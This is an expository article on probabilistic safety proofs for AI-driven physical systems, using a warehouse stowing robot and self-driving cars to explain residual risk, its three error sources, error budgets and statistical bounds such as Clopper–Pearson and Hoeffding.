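# Estimating and Controlling Errors in Probabilistic Safety Proofs for AI Systems

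## What a probabilistic safety proof claims

A probabilistic safety proof is an argument, part mathematical and part statistical, that an AI system's chance of causing harm is below a stated number. Engineers want such arguments for machines that will inevitably fail sometimes, such as self-driving cars and robots that work around people. The number comes with a confidence level and a list of assumptions about the machine and its surroundings, and most problems with these proofs come from the assumptions.

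Suppose the owner of a robot that puts goods on warehouse shelves wants to prove that it fails on fewer than 1 item in 10,000. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks et al., 2025) describes a robot of this kind that Amazon Robotics runs in a large warehouse. It grips an item between two paddles, pushes aside the bin's contents with a thin aluminium plank, and feeds the item in while a second machine holds open the elastic bands across the front. Human observers labelled the outcomes of 100,000 attempts, and the robot stowed the item properly in 85.86% of them. In 9.31%, it could not get the item in but kept hold of it for another try. Something fell on the floor in 3.77%, goods were damaged in 0.24%, and the remaining 0.82% had other flaws, such as an item sticking out of its bin.

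The failure rate therefore ranges from 0.24% to 14%, depending on which failures the owner counts. Damage alone occurs at 24 times the target rate of 1 in 10,000. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of what robots can do, estimates from interviews with roboticists that deployed warehouse robots are over 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Amazon's robot reaches that range only if damage is the only failure counted. Even a robot that is 99.9% reliable fails at ten times the target rate.

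### The claim, term by term

A scenario is one complete course of events that the system may meet. For the warehouse robot it is one attempt to stow one item: the item itself, the clutter in the bin, the way the bands hang, and everything the robot does from grasp to release. Write x for a scenario, and let f(x) be 1 if the robot fails in it and 0 if it does not. He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, define the residual risk as the average of f over the scenarios that occur in use:

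residual risk = E[f(x)], with x drawn from P(x; φ, π)

Here φ is the system's behaviour and π is the behaviour of its operating environment, meaning everything outside the system that affects what happens. The residual risk is an average of zeros and ones, so it equals the probability of failure. The distribution P depends on φ as well as π because the robot's own behaviour partly determines which scenarios it faces. Amazon's planning software decides which item goes into which bin, and a planner that selected riskier placements would produce harder scenarios from the same stock.

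The owner claims that the residual risk is below a threshold θ, here 10⁻⁴, not that it is zero. Amazon's workers stow items more than 14 billion times a year, and the company designed the robot to handle 80% of items. A fleet that took over that share and failed at exactly the threshold rate would fail about 1.1 million times a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the failures cause minor damage to goods or injure workers, and no statistical method can settle that question.

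Nobody can list every scenario that a warehouse will produce, so a proof needs a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls this a world model. In the paper's formal version, the model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a probability distribution over what happens next and what the system observes, or a set of distributions where the modeller is unsure.

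The finished product is a certificate consisting of a bound on the risk, a confidence level, and the assumptions behind the bound. The robot's certificate might put the residual risk at no more than 8 in 100,000, with 95% confidence, provided that the goods are dry and a person has checked them for damage, the bins keep their present design, the mix of products matches last March's, and the software is unchanged. If any of these conditions stops holding, the certificate lapses. He et al. accept that a single software update can change a system's behaviour so much that its makers must redo the proof.

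### Risk and confidence

The certificate contains two probabilities, and readers easily run them together. Written out, with 1−δ for the confidence level, it has the form

P(residual risk < θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The residual risk inside the brackets is the probability, over scenarios, that the robot drops something. The outer P is a probability over the test data that the testers might have collected. It describes how often their procedure would give a true bound if they repeated it on fresh data. He and colleagues draw here on "probably approximately correct" theory, in which "probably" refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the risk.

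The bound on risk and the confidence in that bound can change independently. If the robot completes N independent test scenarios without a failure, θ is an upper bound on its failure rate with confidence 1 − (1 − θ)ᴺ, a result that He and colleagues derive from a related method. For θ = 10⁻⁴, about 30,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence and about 46,000 give 99%. The extra 16,000 runs make a false certificate less likely but do not change the claimed risk.

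Loose wording hides the distinction between a bound on the failure rate and the confidence in that bound. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening, and infer that it "probably" fails less than once per million miles. If failures occur at a constant rate per mile, "probably" here means about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same million miles support an upper bound of roughly three failures per million miles.

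The robot's risk is a fixed but unknown number, while the bound varies from one batch of tests to the next, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that this particular robot is safe. The calculation also assumes that the tests came from the right distribution, so a team can be 99.9% confident about the failure rate of a simulated robot and still know little about the real one.

### Testing, proof of no failure, and proof below a threshold

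He and colleagues compare three ways of supporting a safety claim. The most common is to run the system many times in simulation and report the share of failures, (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ). The scenarios xᵢ come from P(x; φ̂, π̂), where the hats mark a simulated system and a simulated environment. The resulting confidence interval is valid only for the simulator, and He and colleagues warn that it may understate the real risk. Real-world testing uses the actual system and environment, but it takes time and money and sometimes causes injuries. These drawbacks are acceptable for a robot that might drop shampoo, but much less so for a car.

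Another weakness of real-world tests is that people can change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that in the million-mile example, human drivers may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the old record then no longer applies. Deliberate attackers are a bigger problem. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got round its safeguards within a day.

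The other extreme is a proof that no scenario leads to failure, which He and colleagues call provable deterministic safety. This has worked for systems in simple surroundings. For the warehouse robot, the proof would have to cover every product in every state of every bin. That includes one of Amazon's recorded failures, in which a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of the bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor. The computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the AI model. The analysis must also be conservative, so it treats many harmless situations as dangerous. He and colleagues know of no case where anyone has established that a self-driving car will never crash.

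Provable probabilistic safety, as they call the route they favour, requires only a proof that E[f(x)] < θ. Some scenarios may end in failure, as long as their combined probability is low enough. This makes statistical methods usable again, and the work can look just like testing, with thousands of simulated runs and a count of failures. But the inequality concerns P(x; φ, π), without the hats, so anyone who claims it must also bound the gap between the simulation and the world.

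Dalrymple and colleagues rank verification methods from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, through various kinds of testing, to level 9, which gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A proof that failure is impossible is the special case where the bound is zero. But they define the guarantee relative to the world model. If the model of the warehouse is bad, a robot with a flawless level 9 proof could still break things often in the actual warehouse.

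### Where the idea comes from

Engineers have long estimated the probability of disasters, a practice called quantitative risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, use logic diagrams to trace how each could lead to a failure, and estimate the probability of each path from past experience and expert judgement. For example, if two redundant sensors each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Without independence, this bound may not hold.

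He and colleagues object that different experts reach different figures for the same system, and argue that their own approach avoids this by sampling scenarios from a model fitted to real data. This seems only half right, because somebody still has to decide what f counts as a failure and choose the data from which the environment model learns. In Amazon's data, the choice of what counts as a failure alone changes the answer by a factor of almost 60. The newer approach does make the environment model's error an explicit quantity in the proof, which others can try to measure.

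The application to advanced AI owes much to the proposal by Dalrymple et al. for "guaranteed safe AI". They argue that tests alone can never justify high confidence in a dangerous system, and that its developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but after engineers developed a better theory, fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade. Besides the world model, the proposal calls for a safety specification, a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification and issues the certificate. Researchers still disagree about whether anyone can build an accurate enough world model for an open-ended setting. A year later, He et al. adopted the same aim for AI that operates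 physical machines, and gave separate names to the errors that can make the result false.

### Which threshold

He and colleagues cite three thresholds at which society might accept large-scale use. The threshold for aircraft is 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour, from European certification rules. At that rate, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would average one failure per century. The threshold for robots that handle objects is 10⁻⁴ per item, the figure used in the warehouse example. For self-driving cars, they give a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", an unusual unit that should be checked.

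The figure comes from a survey of 499 people reported in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019). *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* (Liu, Wang and Vincent) describes the method and gives the numbers. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls in China and showed them statements of the form "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with frequencies from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million. 260 respondents judged these risks for self-driving cars and the rest for human drivers. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers to estimate the frequency that half of the respondents would accept, which was 5 × 10⁻⁷ for self-driving cars.

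The number is a rate of deaths, not crashes, per person per year. In a country of 1.4 billion people, it would allow about 700 road deaths a year. The actual rate in China that Liu and colleagues use for comparison, 18.8 deaths per 100,000 people, is 376 times as high. South Korean respondents accepted 2.2 × 10⁻⁶, more than four times the rate Chinese respondents accepted. The threshold is better evidence of what people say they want than of what they will tolerate, because it varies this much between two countries and existing traffic exceeds it by a factor of hundreds.

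The residual risk is a probability per scenario, so if a scenario is one drive, the owner of a self-driving fleet must convert the survey's annual figure to a risk per drive. Suppose, for illustration, that everyone travels only in self-driving cars and takes 500 drives per year. The survey's figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year then becomes one death per billion drives. Reading 5 × 10⁻⁷ as the chance of a crash on each drive would give a different claim, because the figure would be 500 times too high and would cover nonfatal crashes as well as deaths.

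### Three ways to get the risk wrong

Once θ is fixed and its unit is clear, the warehouse owner runs the simulator and finds a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The real rate may still be higher than 1 in 10,000 because of three errors that He and colleagues distinguish.

Sampling error is the difference between the failure rate in a finite number of simulated runs and the simulator's true rate. Suppose the permitted rate is 1 failure in 10,000 stows, and the owner simulates 20,000 stows and sees one failure, half the permitted rate. A simulator whose true rate is twice the limit would still produce at most one failure about 9% of the time, so 20,000 runs are too few to rule out that rate confidently.

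Simulation error arises because the simulated system behaves differently from the real one. When Amazon's robot handles items two millimetres thick or less, its jaws flex slightly, and it has difficulty sensing whether it has let go. A simulated gripper with perfectly stiff jaws would release every such item cleanly. More runs would not reduce this error, because they would only measure the simulated gripper's behaviour more precisely.

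Distribution-modelling error arises when the modelled environment produces scenarios at different rates from the real one. The warehouse stocks more than a million different products and new ones keep arriving, so any simulated mix of items is soon out of date. Books are a known problem because their pages fold back against neighbouring items on the way in. Suppose the robot fails on 5 in 10,000 books and 0.5 in 10,000 other items. If books make up 5% of the simulated stock, the overall risk is about 0.7 in 10,000 and the robot passes. If they make up 20% of the real stock, the risk is 1.4 in 10,000 and the robot should not have passed, even though the simulator modelled every item correctly. Mistakes in modelling the elastic bands are also distribution-modelling errors, since the bands are part of the shelf and so of the environment.

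Each error can make the robot look better or worse than it is. For example, a simulated gripper that is clumsier than the real one would make it look worse. He and colleagues therefore take the absolute value of each error, and prove that the real risk is at most the observed failure rate plus these three values.

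## How the three errors add up

He and colleagues call this result Theorem 1. Its short proof starts with the risk the owner cares about, that of the real robot in the real warehouse, and replaces one real thing at a time with a model until it reaches the test data.

Write R(φ, π) for the residual risk, which as an integral is ∫ f(x) p(x; φ, π) dx. R(φ, π̂) is the real robot's risk in the modelled warehouse, R(φ̂, π̂) is the simulated robot's risk in the modelled warehouse, and r is the failure rate observed in n simulated runs. Adding and subtracting the two intermediate integrals, and r, gives

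R(φ, π) = r + [R(φ̂, π̂) − r] + [R(φ, π̂) − R(φ̂, π̂)] + [R(φ, π) − R(φ, π̂)]

Everything on the right cancels except R(φ, π), so the equation is exact. The brackets are, in order, the sampling error, the simulation error and the distribution-modelling error. No number is larger than its absolute value, so replacing each bracket by its absolute value can only increase the right-hand side (mathematicians know this step as the triangle inequality):

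R(φ, π) ≤ r + |sampling error| + |simulation error| + |distribution-modelling error|

If the right-hand side is below θ, so is the real risk.

The absolute values make the bound looser than it needs to be. In the earlier example with the books, the real robot fails on 0.725 items in 10,000 with the simulated stock and on 1.4 with the real stock. Suppose the simulated gripper is clumsier than the real one and fails on 1.0 in 10,000, and the test runs show 0.9. The signed errors are +0.1, −0.275 and +0.675, which take 0.9 to the correct 1.4. With absolute values the bound is 1.95, because the 0.275 is added even though the clumsier gripper makes the simulation overestimate the risk. A tighter proof would need only an upper limit on each signed error, and could give a lower bound when a simulator is known to overestimate the risk.

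R(φ, π̂) describes the real robot in the modelled warehouse. Engineers cannot run this experiment exactly, because a physical robot needs physical bins, but they can approximate it in a test hall stocked to match the model. An ordinary trial in the warehouse compares the simulator with R(φ, π) directly, so it measures the simulation error and the distribution-modelling error together. That is enough for a certificate, which depends only on their sum, but engineers cannot tell from the result whether to fix the gripper model or the stock list.

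### What the theorem leaves undone

Theorem 1 holds for any simulator, even one from which the owner learns nothing about the real risk. For example, if the robot never drops anything in the simulator, the observed rate and the sampling error are both zero, so the other two errors must add up to at least the real risk.

The last bracket contains p(x; φ, π), the true distribution of scenarios. Anyone who could calculate that bracket exactly could also calculate the risk exactly and would not need a simulator. The theorem lists the quantities to bound but gives no bounds for them, which He and colleagues treat as open problems. For the operating environment, they propose estimating the density ratio, which is how many times more likely a scenario is under one distribution than under another. For the robot, they propose modelling the gap between simulation and reality from scenarios collected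 in both.

The theorem also does not include a confidence level, although any useful limit on the sampling error will sometimes be wrong, as will limits on the other errors that come from data.

### Setting aside the scenarios already proved safe

He and colleagues make the problem smaller with a verified region Ω, a set of scenarios in which a formal analysis has proved that the system does not fail, so all failures lie outside Ω. For the warehouse robot, Ω might contain every attempt to put a rigid box into a half-empty bin. Let 1/α be the probability that a scenario falls outside Ω. If α = 100, the proof covers 99% of stows.

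The owner can now use every simulated run on the difficult 1%. Failures are 100 times as common there as overall, so the owner must multiply the observed rate by 1/α to recover the overall risk. The paper's main statement of Theorem 1 omits this factor, though the supplement includes it. Without the factor, the inequality is still true, but the term the paper calls the sampling error no longer shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows. If the overall risk is 10⁻⁶, the failure rate outside Ω is 10⁻⁴, and even with a perfect simulator and unlimited runs the bound approaches about 2 × 10⁻⁴, roughly 200 times the real risk.

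According to Theorem 2, also in the supplement, setting Ω aside reduces the overall error. The proof treats n runs outside Ω as equivalent to αn ordinary runs, and then takes the sampling error from αn runs to be strictly smaller than that from n runs. This step is wrong because both errors are random, so more runs make a large error less likely but don't guarantee a smaller one. Suppose the simulator's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. One failure in 10,000 runs gives exactly the right estimate, while 105 failures in a million runs give an estimate that is off by 5 in a million.

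A comparison of variances rescues most of the claim. If p is the overall risk in the simulator, the variance of the estimate is

without Ω: p(1 − p)/n

with Ω: p(1/α − p)/n

The second formula holds because each run outside Ω fails with probability αp, so its variance is αp(1 − αp). Multiplying the estimate by 1/α then divides the estimate's variance by α². Since 1/α is less than 1, the variance with Ω is always smaller for the same number of runs. With α = 100 and p = 10⁻⁶, the variance falls by a factor of about 100, so the standard error, which is its square root, falls by a factor of about 10. After a million runs, the standard error would be 10⁻⁶ without Ω, as large as the risk itself, and 10⁻⁷ with Ω.

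A partial proof can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates the saving for ordinary computer programs. Showing with 95% confidence that a program fails on at most one input in a billion takes about 3 billion random runs without a failure. If a proof covers all but a thousandth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, 3 million failure-free runs on the remainder are enough. If it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough, and if the remainder is a billionth or less, no runs are needed.

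In practice, the gain depends on where the failures are and how much the proof covers. Ray and Thakkar built a tool that alternates between proving regions safe and sampling from the rest, and tested it on 126 benchmark programs with a budget of 2,000 runs. It gave a narrower interval than plain sampling on 64 of them and a wider one on 62. But it gave an exact answer for 59 programs, which plain sampling never did.

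Theorem 2 guarantees less than it appears to, because only the sampling error shrinks. The supplement's equations show that the other two errors don't change, because f is zero throughout Ω and so Ω never contributed to them. If the verified region contains only rigid boxes, a mistake about the number of books adds as much error as before. He and colleagues make a stronger case when they say that the errors become easier to control, since the engineers can concentrate on modelling a small set of scenarios.

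The factor 1/α is itself an estimate from the environment model. If 1% of stows fall outside Ω in the model but 2% do in reality, the real risk is twice the calculated one, assuming the failure rate outside Ω is correct. Ray and Thakkar allow for this by adding the error in each region's probability to the final bound. But they chose the input distributions for their experiments themselves, so that error is always zero. They leave distributions learned from data to future work, and those are the only kind available for a warehouse or a city street.

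### Sharing out the confidence

Each of the three errors now needs an upper limit, and each limit can be wrong. Suppose the owner wants 95% confidence in the whole certificate, so δ is 5%. The owner might let the limit on the sampling error be wrong 1% of the time, and the limits on the simulation and distribution-modelling errors be wrong 2% of the time each. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is then at most 1% + 2% + 2% = 5%. This rule is called the union bound, and it holds however the errors are related.

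The rule is only slightly conservative. If the three limits were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 95.08%, so an owner who could prove independence would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point over the 95% that the rule guarantees.

Many kinds of certificates use this bookkeeping. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the difference between a simulator and a real machine with probability at least 1 − β₁ − β₂, where β₁ and β₂ are the permitted failure rates of two statistical steps. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes a "delta ledger", a table that lists each possible failure and the share of δ it uses. The shares add up to three quarters of δ, and the paper attributes the unused quarter to pessimistic accounting.

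An owner can still use the rule without knowing in advance how many checks the proof will need. *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability* (2026) gives the jth simulated check a share of δ/(j(j + 1)). The shares are δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on, and their sum never exceeds δ, however many checks are run. Later checks need more data to meet their stricter limits.

These shares cover only bad luck in the data. If the proportion of books is a manager's guess, none of the 5% covers the chance that the guess is wrong.

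### The robot's error budget

The warehouse owner's robot fails twice in 100,000 simulated stows, an observed rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is a fifth of the 10⁻⁴ threshold. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts the 99% upper bound on the simulator's failure rate at about 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. That leaves 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ for the simulation error and the distribution-modelling error together.

In the example with the books, the distribution-modelling error alone was 6.75 × 10⁻⁵, about four times this remainder. Even if the simulated gripper were perfect and the whole remainder were allotted to error in modelling the stock, the true share of books could be no more than 8.6%, compared with 5% in the model. Showing that the gap is this small by counting real failures could take more physical stows than the 30,000 failure-free ones that would prove the claim directly.

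More simulated runs would help at first. If the simulator went on failing at the same rate, the budget would change as follows:

| Simulated runs | Failures | 99% upper bound on the simulator's rate | Left for the other two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000,000 | 200 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

The first 900,000 extra runs quadruple the room for the other errors, and the next 9 million add little. More runs can never raise that room above 8 × 10⁻⁵, because the simulated robot fails on 2 items in 100,000. After that, the owner can only improve the robot or learn more about the real warehouse.

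### Additive and multiplicative errors

All the errors in Theorem 1 are additive, so the real risk exceeds the modelled risk by at most some amount a. Under a multiplicative bound, the real risk would be at most c times the modelled risk. The difference matters little for common failures, but for rare ones it can determine whether a proof is possible.

Uncertainty about the size of Ω is a simple case. Suppose the owner knows that between 0.9% and 1.1% of stows fall outside Ω. If the owner treats this uncertainty as an additive error, it adds at least 0.001 to the bound, which is ten times the robot's threshold. But the risk is the probability of falling outside Ω multiplied by the failure rate there, so the uncertainty actually raises the risk by at most a tenth of its calculated value. The owner is lucky here that the multiplicative bound follows from the structure of the problem.

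Self-driving cars usually don't have this advantage. For the arithmetic, we can treat the threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁷ as a probability per drive, although the survey behind it asked about deaths per person per year. Suppose someone proves that a traffic model gets the probability of every possible event right to within 0.001, which would be a remarkable achievement. No matter how many simulated drives the car completed without a crash, we could certify only that the risk is at most 0.001, which is 2,000 times the threshold. A multiplicative error of 2 would be far more useful, because the engineers would only need to get the simulated risk below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

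A model can score well on the usual measures of accuracy and still be badly wrong about the chance of a crash. Suppose the model puts that chance at 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the real world is just like the model except that 1 drive in 1,000 ends in a crash. The relative entropy between the two, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio, is only about 0.007, so an engineer using this measure would see an excellent fit. Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain that the average is enough to limit the error in ordinary quantities, but the probability of a rare event also depends on how often the density ratio becomes very large. At a relative entropy of 14.5, every drive in the real world could end in a crash, and *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) shows that the upper bound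 on the risk is then 1.

A multiplicative bound follows if the density ratio never exceeds c outside Ω, meaning that no scenario there is more than c times as likely in reality as in the model. Scenarios inside Ω are exempt because they cause no failures, so a verified region does help with model error here. The condition is still hard to meet outside Ω. For example, if a product is missing from the simulated stock, it has probability zero in the model, and no finite c satisfies the condition.

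Birrell and colleagues call the condition "an untenable restriction in many cases" and illustrate the problem with the lifetimes of 124 lithium-ion batteries. Very few of the batteries failed early, so the data provide little information about early failures. Under a model fitted to the data, such failures become increasingly rare as the lifetime approaches zero. Their true probability might fall more slowly, which is the possibility that would worry a safety engineer. But the density ratio would then have no upper limit, so assuming a finite c rules out that possibility.

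They work with weaker conditions instead, which allow the density ratio to be very large as long as this happens rarely enough. One simple case of the bound they build on is

real risk ≤ √(modelled risk × (1 + v))

where v is the variance of the density ratio when scenarios come from the model. The square root is expensive. Even if v is close to zero, a modelled risk of 10⁻¹⁰ proves only that the real risk is below about 10⁻⁵, and a claim of 5 × 10⁻⁷ needs a modelled risk of 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Other cases of the bound give better results if the density ratio is better behaved, but then somebody has to show that it is.

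### Errors that build up over many steps

The errors in Theorem 1 are measured over whole scenarios, but engineers often check a model one step at a time, for example by comparing the positions of the simulated and real grippers after a tenth of a second. Small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole scenario.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe relative to the model, then the system is safe in the real world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the system runs for a million steps, this lower bound is only about 37%, even if the proof is flawless. To guarantee 99.99% over the same million steps, ε would have to be about 10⁻¹⁰.

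This calculation is pessimistic because it counts every mistake in the model as a possible disaster. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows how far better mathematics can reduce that pessimism. The simulation lemma is a standard result in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and error. It limits how wrong a prediction can be when it comes from an imperfect model. Older proofs add up the error of each step, so over a long enough run the total exceeds 100% and is meaningless. Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the real and modelled distributions, which is the part of the probability on which they agree. If ε is the largest share of the probability that the model can misplace in one step, at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the overlap remains after t steps, so the limit on the error approaches 100% but never exceeds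 it.

They also prove that no general theorem can improve on the resulting bound on the prediction error, because any such theorem must cover an example of two worlds that attain it. In one, a system in a good state stays there forever. In the other, it has a small chance at each step of entering a bad state that it never leaves. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress must come from training better simulators, since further analysis of the gap can't tighten the bound.

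For safety proofs, using the exact formula instead of simple addition makes almost no difference. *RECREG* (2026), which describes a way to keep learning systems within safety rules, still uses a version in which the worst-case error grows in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose one stow takes 100 steps and ε is one in a million. Simple addition gives an error of 10⁻⁴, and the exact formula gives about 5 × 10⁻⁹ less. The two differ noticeably only when the error is already far too large for a certificate.

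A real robot often recovers from small errors. If an item slips by a millimetre more than the model predicted, the robot can sense the change and adjust its grip, so the mistake disappears instead of growing. A proof can rely on this only if it includes a separate argument that the robot corrects such errors reliably. Without that argument, the owner has to assume that no error is corrected. An error of one in a million per step would then use up the robot's whole threshold of 10⁻⁴ in a single stow. To fit into the 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ left over from the 100,000 test runs, the model could be wrong on at most 1.6 steps in 10 million, even if the simulated stock were exactly right.

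## Counting failures in test runs

Sampling error is the only one of the three errors that a tester can bound just by counting runs and failures. If the n simulated runs are independent and each ends in failure or success, the number of failures, k, follows a binomial distribution, however complicated the robot or its surroundings.

### The exact bound

The standard method dates from 1934 and bears the names of the statisticians Clopper and Pearson. For each possible failure rate q, the tester calculates how likely a simulator with that rate would be to produce k failures or fewer in n runs. If this probability is below δ, the results are too good for that rate to be credible, and the method rules it out. The upper bound is the highest rate that survives:

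upper bound = the largest q for which P(at most k failures in n runs) ≥ δ

The bound can fall below the true failure rate only if the test runs happen to produce unusually few failures, which has probability at most δ. The 99% bounds in the warehouse robot's error budget come from this calculation.

The earlier formula for runs without a failure is the case k = 0. Rearranged to give the number of runs that will establish a threshold θ, it becomes the zero-failure rule:

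n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ)

The figure for self-driving cars is 5 × 10⁻⁷, again treated as a risk per drive. At 95% confidence, ln δ is −2.996 and ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −5 × 10⁻⁷, so the developer needs 5.99 million simulated drives without a crash. If a drive lasts 20 minutes and the simulator runs at normal speed, those drives take 2 million hours, or about 12 weeks on 1,000 computers.

A safe car can easily fail this test. A car with half the permitted risk has only a 22% chance of completing 6 million drives without a crash, and one with a tenth of the permitted risk has a 74% chance. A developer who expects an occasional crash must plan for more drives, because the exact bound falls below the threshold after 9.5 million drives with one crash and 12.6 million with two.

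### Other formulas

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of any quantity between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its true value. To estimate a failure rate to within ε in either direction, it requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's interval needs about 1.8 × 10¹² runs. This is 300,000 times as many as the exact test needs, even though the margin is twice the threshold. The interval needs so many runs because it assumes the worst-case variance of 1/4, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out. A fair coin toss has that variance, but the variance for a car that crashes on 1 drive in 2 million is 500,000 times smaller.

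The waste is modest for mid-range probabilities. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate the number of runs needed to estimate any probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's formula needs 18,445 runs, while the Clopper–Pearson method needs at most 9,701.

Bernstein-type formulas reduce the waste by taking the variance into account. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, give a version that estimates the variance from the data, with the margin

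√(2σ̂² ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where σ̂² is the observed variance. If no run fails, σ̂² is zero and only the last term remains. As an upper bound, it falls below 5 × 10⁻⁷ after about 17 million runs, nearly three times as many as the exact method needs. The formula is more useful when outcomes can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of an item's value that the robot destroys.

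The textbook normal approximation understates how high the failure rate could be. If r is the observed failure rate in n runs, its 95% upper bound is r + 1.645√(r(1 − r)/n). When r is zero, the bound is also zero, so ten successful runs would be enough to conclude that a system never fails. The bound is still too low after one failure in a million runs, when the formula gives 2.6 per million and the exact method gives 4.7. Budde and colleagues tested a two-sided normal interval on a small model in which a rare, large value accounts for the whole average. With 500 runs, the supposedly 95% interval contained the true average only 39% of the time. That is also the chance that 500 runs will include at least one event with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

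### Bounding the cost of failures

Counting failures gives a dented box the same weight as an injured worker. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) therefore bounds how badly a run goes, measured by any numerical score the tester chooses, as well as the failure probability, for which it uses the exact bound above. It also bounds two measures of risk common in finance. If higher scores are worse, the value-at-risk at level τ is the score that a fraction τ of runs do not exceed, and the conditional value-at-risk is the average score of the worst 1 − τ of runs.

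To bound the value-at-risk, the tester sorts the observed costs from lowest to highest and picks the one at a position that depends only on n, τ and δ. With 100 runs, a level of 70% and δ = 0.2, the bound is the 75th lowest cost. This bound is too low only if at least 75 of the 100 runs fall below the true 70% level, which has a probability of about 16%. The method needs at least ln δ / ln τ runs, which is the zero-failure rule with τ in place of 1 − θ. So a developer also needs about 6 million drives to bound the cost that only 1 drive in 2 million exceeds.

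The conditional value-at-risk is harder to bound, because a catastrophe too rare to appear in the tests could dominate the average. The tester must know the highest possible loss in advance, and the bound treats a fraction √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the runs as though they had reached it. With 100 runs and δ = 0.2, that is 9% of the runs. The fraction must also be no larger than the tail. For the worst 1 drive in 2 million at 95% confidence, meeting this condition takes 6 × 10¹² runs, a million times as many as bounding the value-at-risk takes.

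Vincent and colleagues checked their bounds on simulated robots that run, walk and swim. For each measure, they fixed one sequence of movements and estimated the true value from 10,000 runs. They then calculated the bound 1,000 times, using 100 new runs each time. Every bound held in at least 80% of the repetitions, the minimum guaranteed when δ is 0.2. The bounds on failure probability and value-at-risk were close to the true values, and the bound on conditional value-at-risk was looser.

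This is good evidence that the formulas are correct, but only for fairly common failures. At 80% confidence, 100 runs without a failure show only that the risk is below 1.6%. The same simulator also supplied the true values, though the paper offers a correction for simulators that differ from reality.

### Stopping when the results look good

The exact bound assumes that the tester chose the number of runs before seeing any results. Suppose instead that a developer plans 6 million drives, sees a crash, and keeps testing until the bound drops below the threshold. The table shows the results if the car's risk in the simulator is exactly 5 × 10⁻⁷, so that a certificate of a lower risk would be false.

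| Crashes so far | Drives after which the 95% bound reaches the threshold | Chance that the car has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 million | 5.0% |
| 1 | 9.5 million | 7.6% |
| 2 | 12.6 million | 9.4% |
| 5 | 21.0 million | 12.8% |

Each bound would be wrong at most 5% of the time if the developer had planned that number of drives from the start. Checking as the drives go on gives the developer repeated chances to pass by luck, and if the testing can continue indefinitely, the car is certain to pass eventually. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the usual intervals, including Hoeffding's and Clopper and Pearson's, share this defect. A tester who keeps checking is certain to eventually find an interval that misses the true value.

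Professional software makes the same mistake. Statistical model checkers run a model of a system many times and report a probability with a confidence level. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of 11 such tools. Of the eight that can work with a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, meaning that its intervals contain the true value at least as often as the confidence level requires. Ten can keep sampling until they reach a given precision, but only two of those used a sound method for probabilities, and both relied on Hoeffding's formula. UPPAAL SMC, for example, was sound with a fixed number of runs but unsound when sampling to a given precision, because it rechecked the Clopper–Pearson interval as the runs came in.

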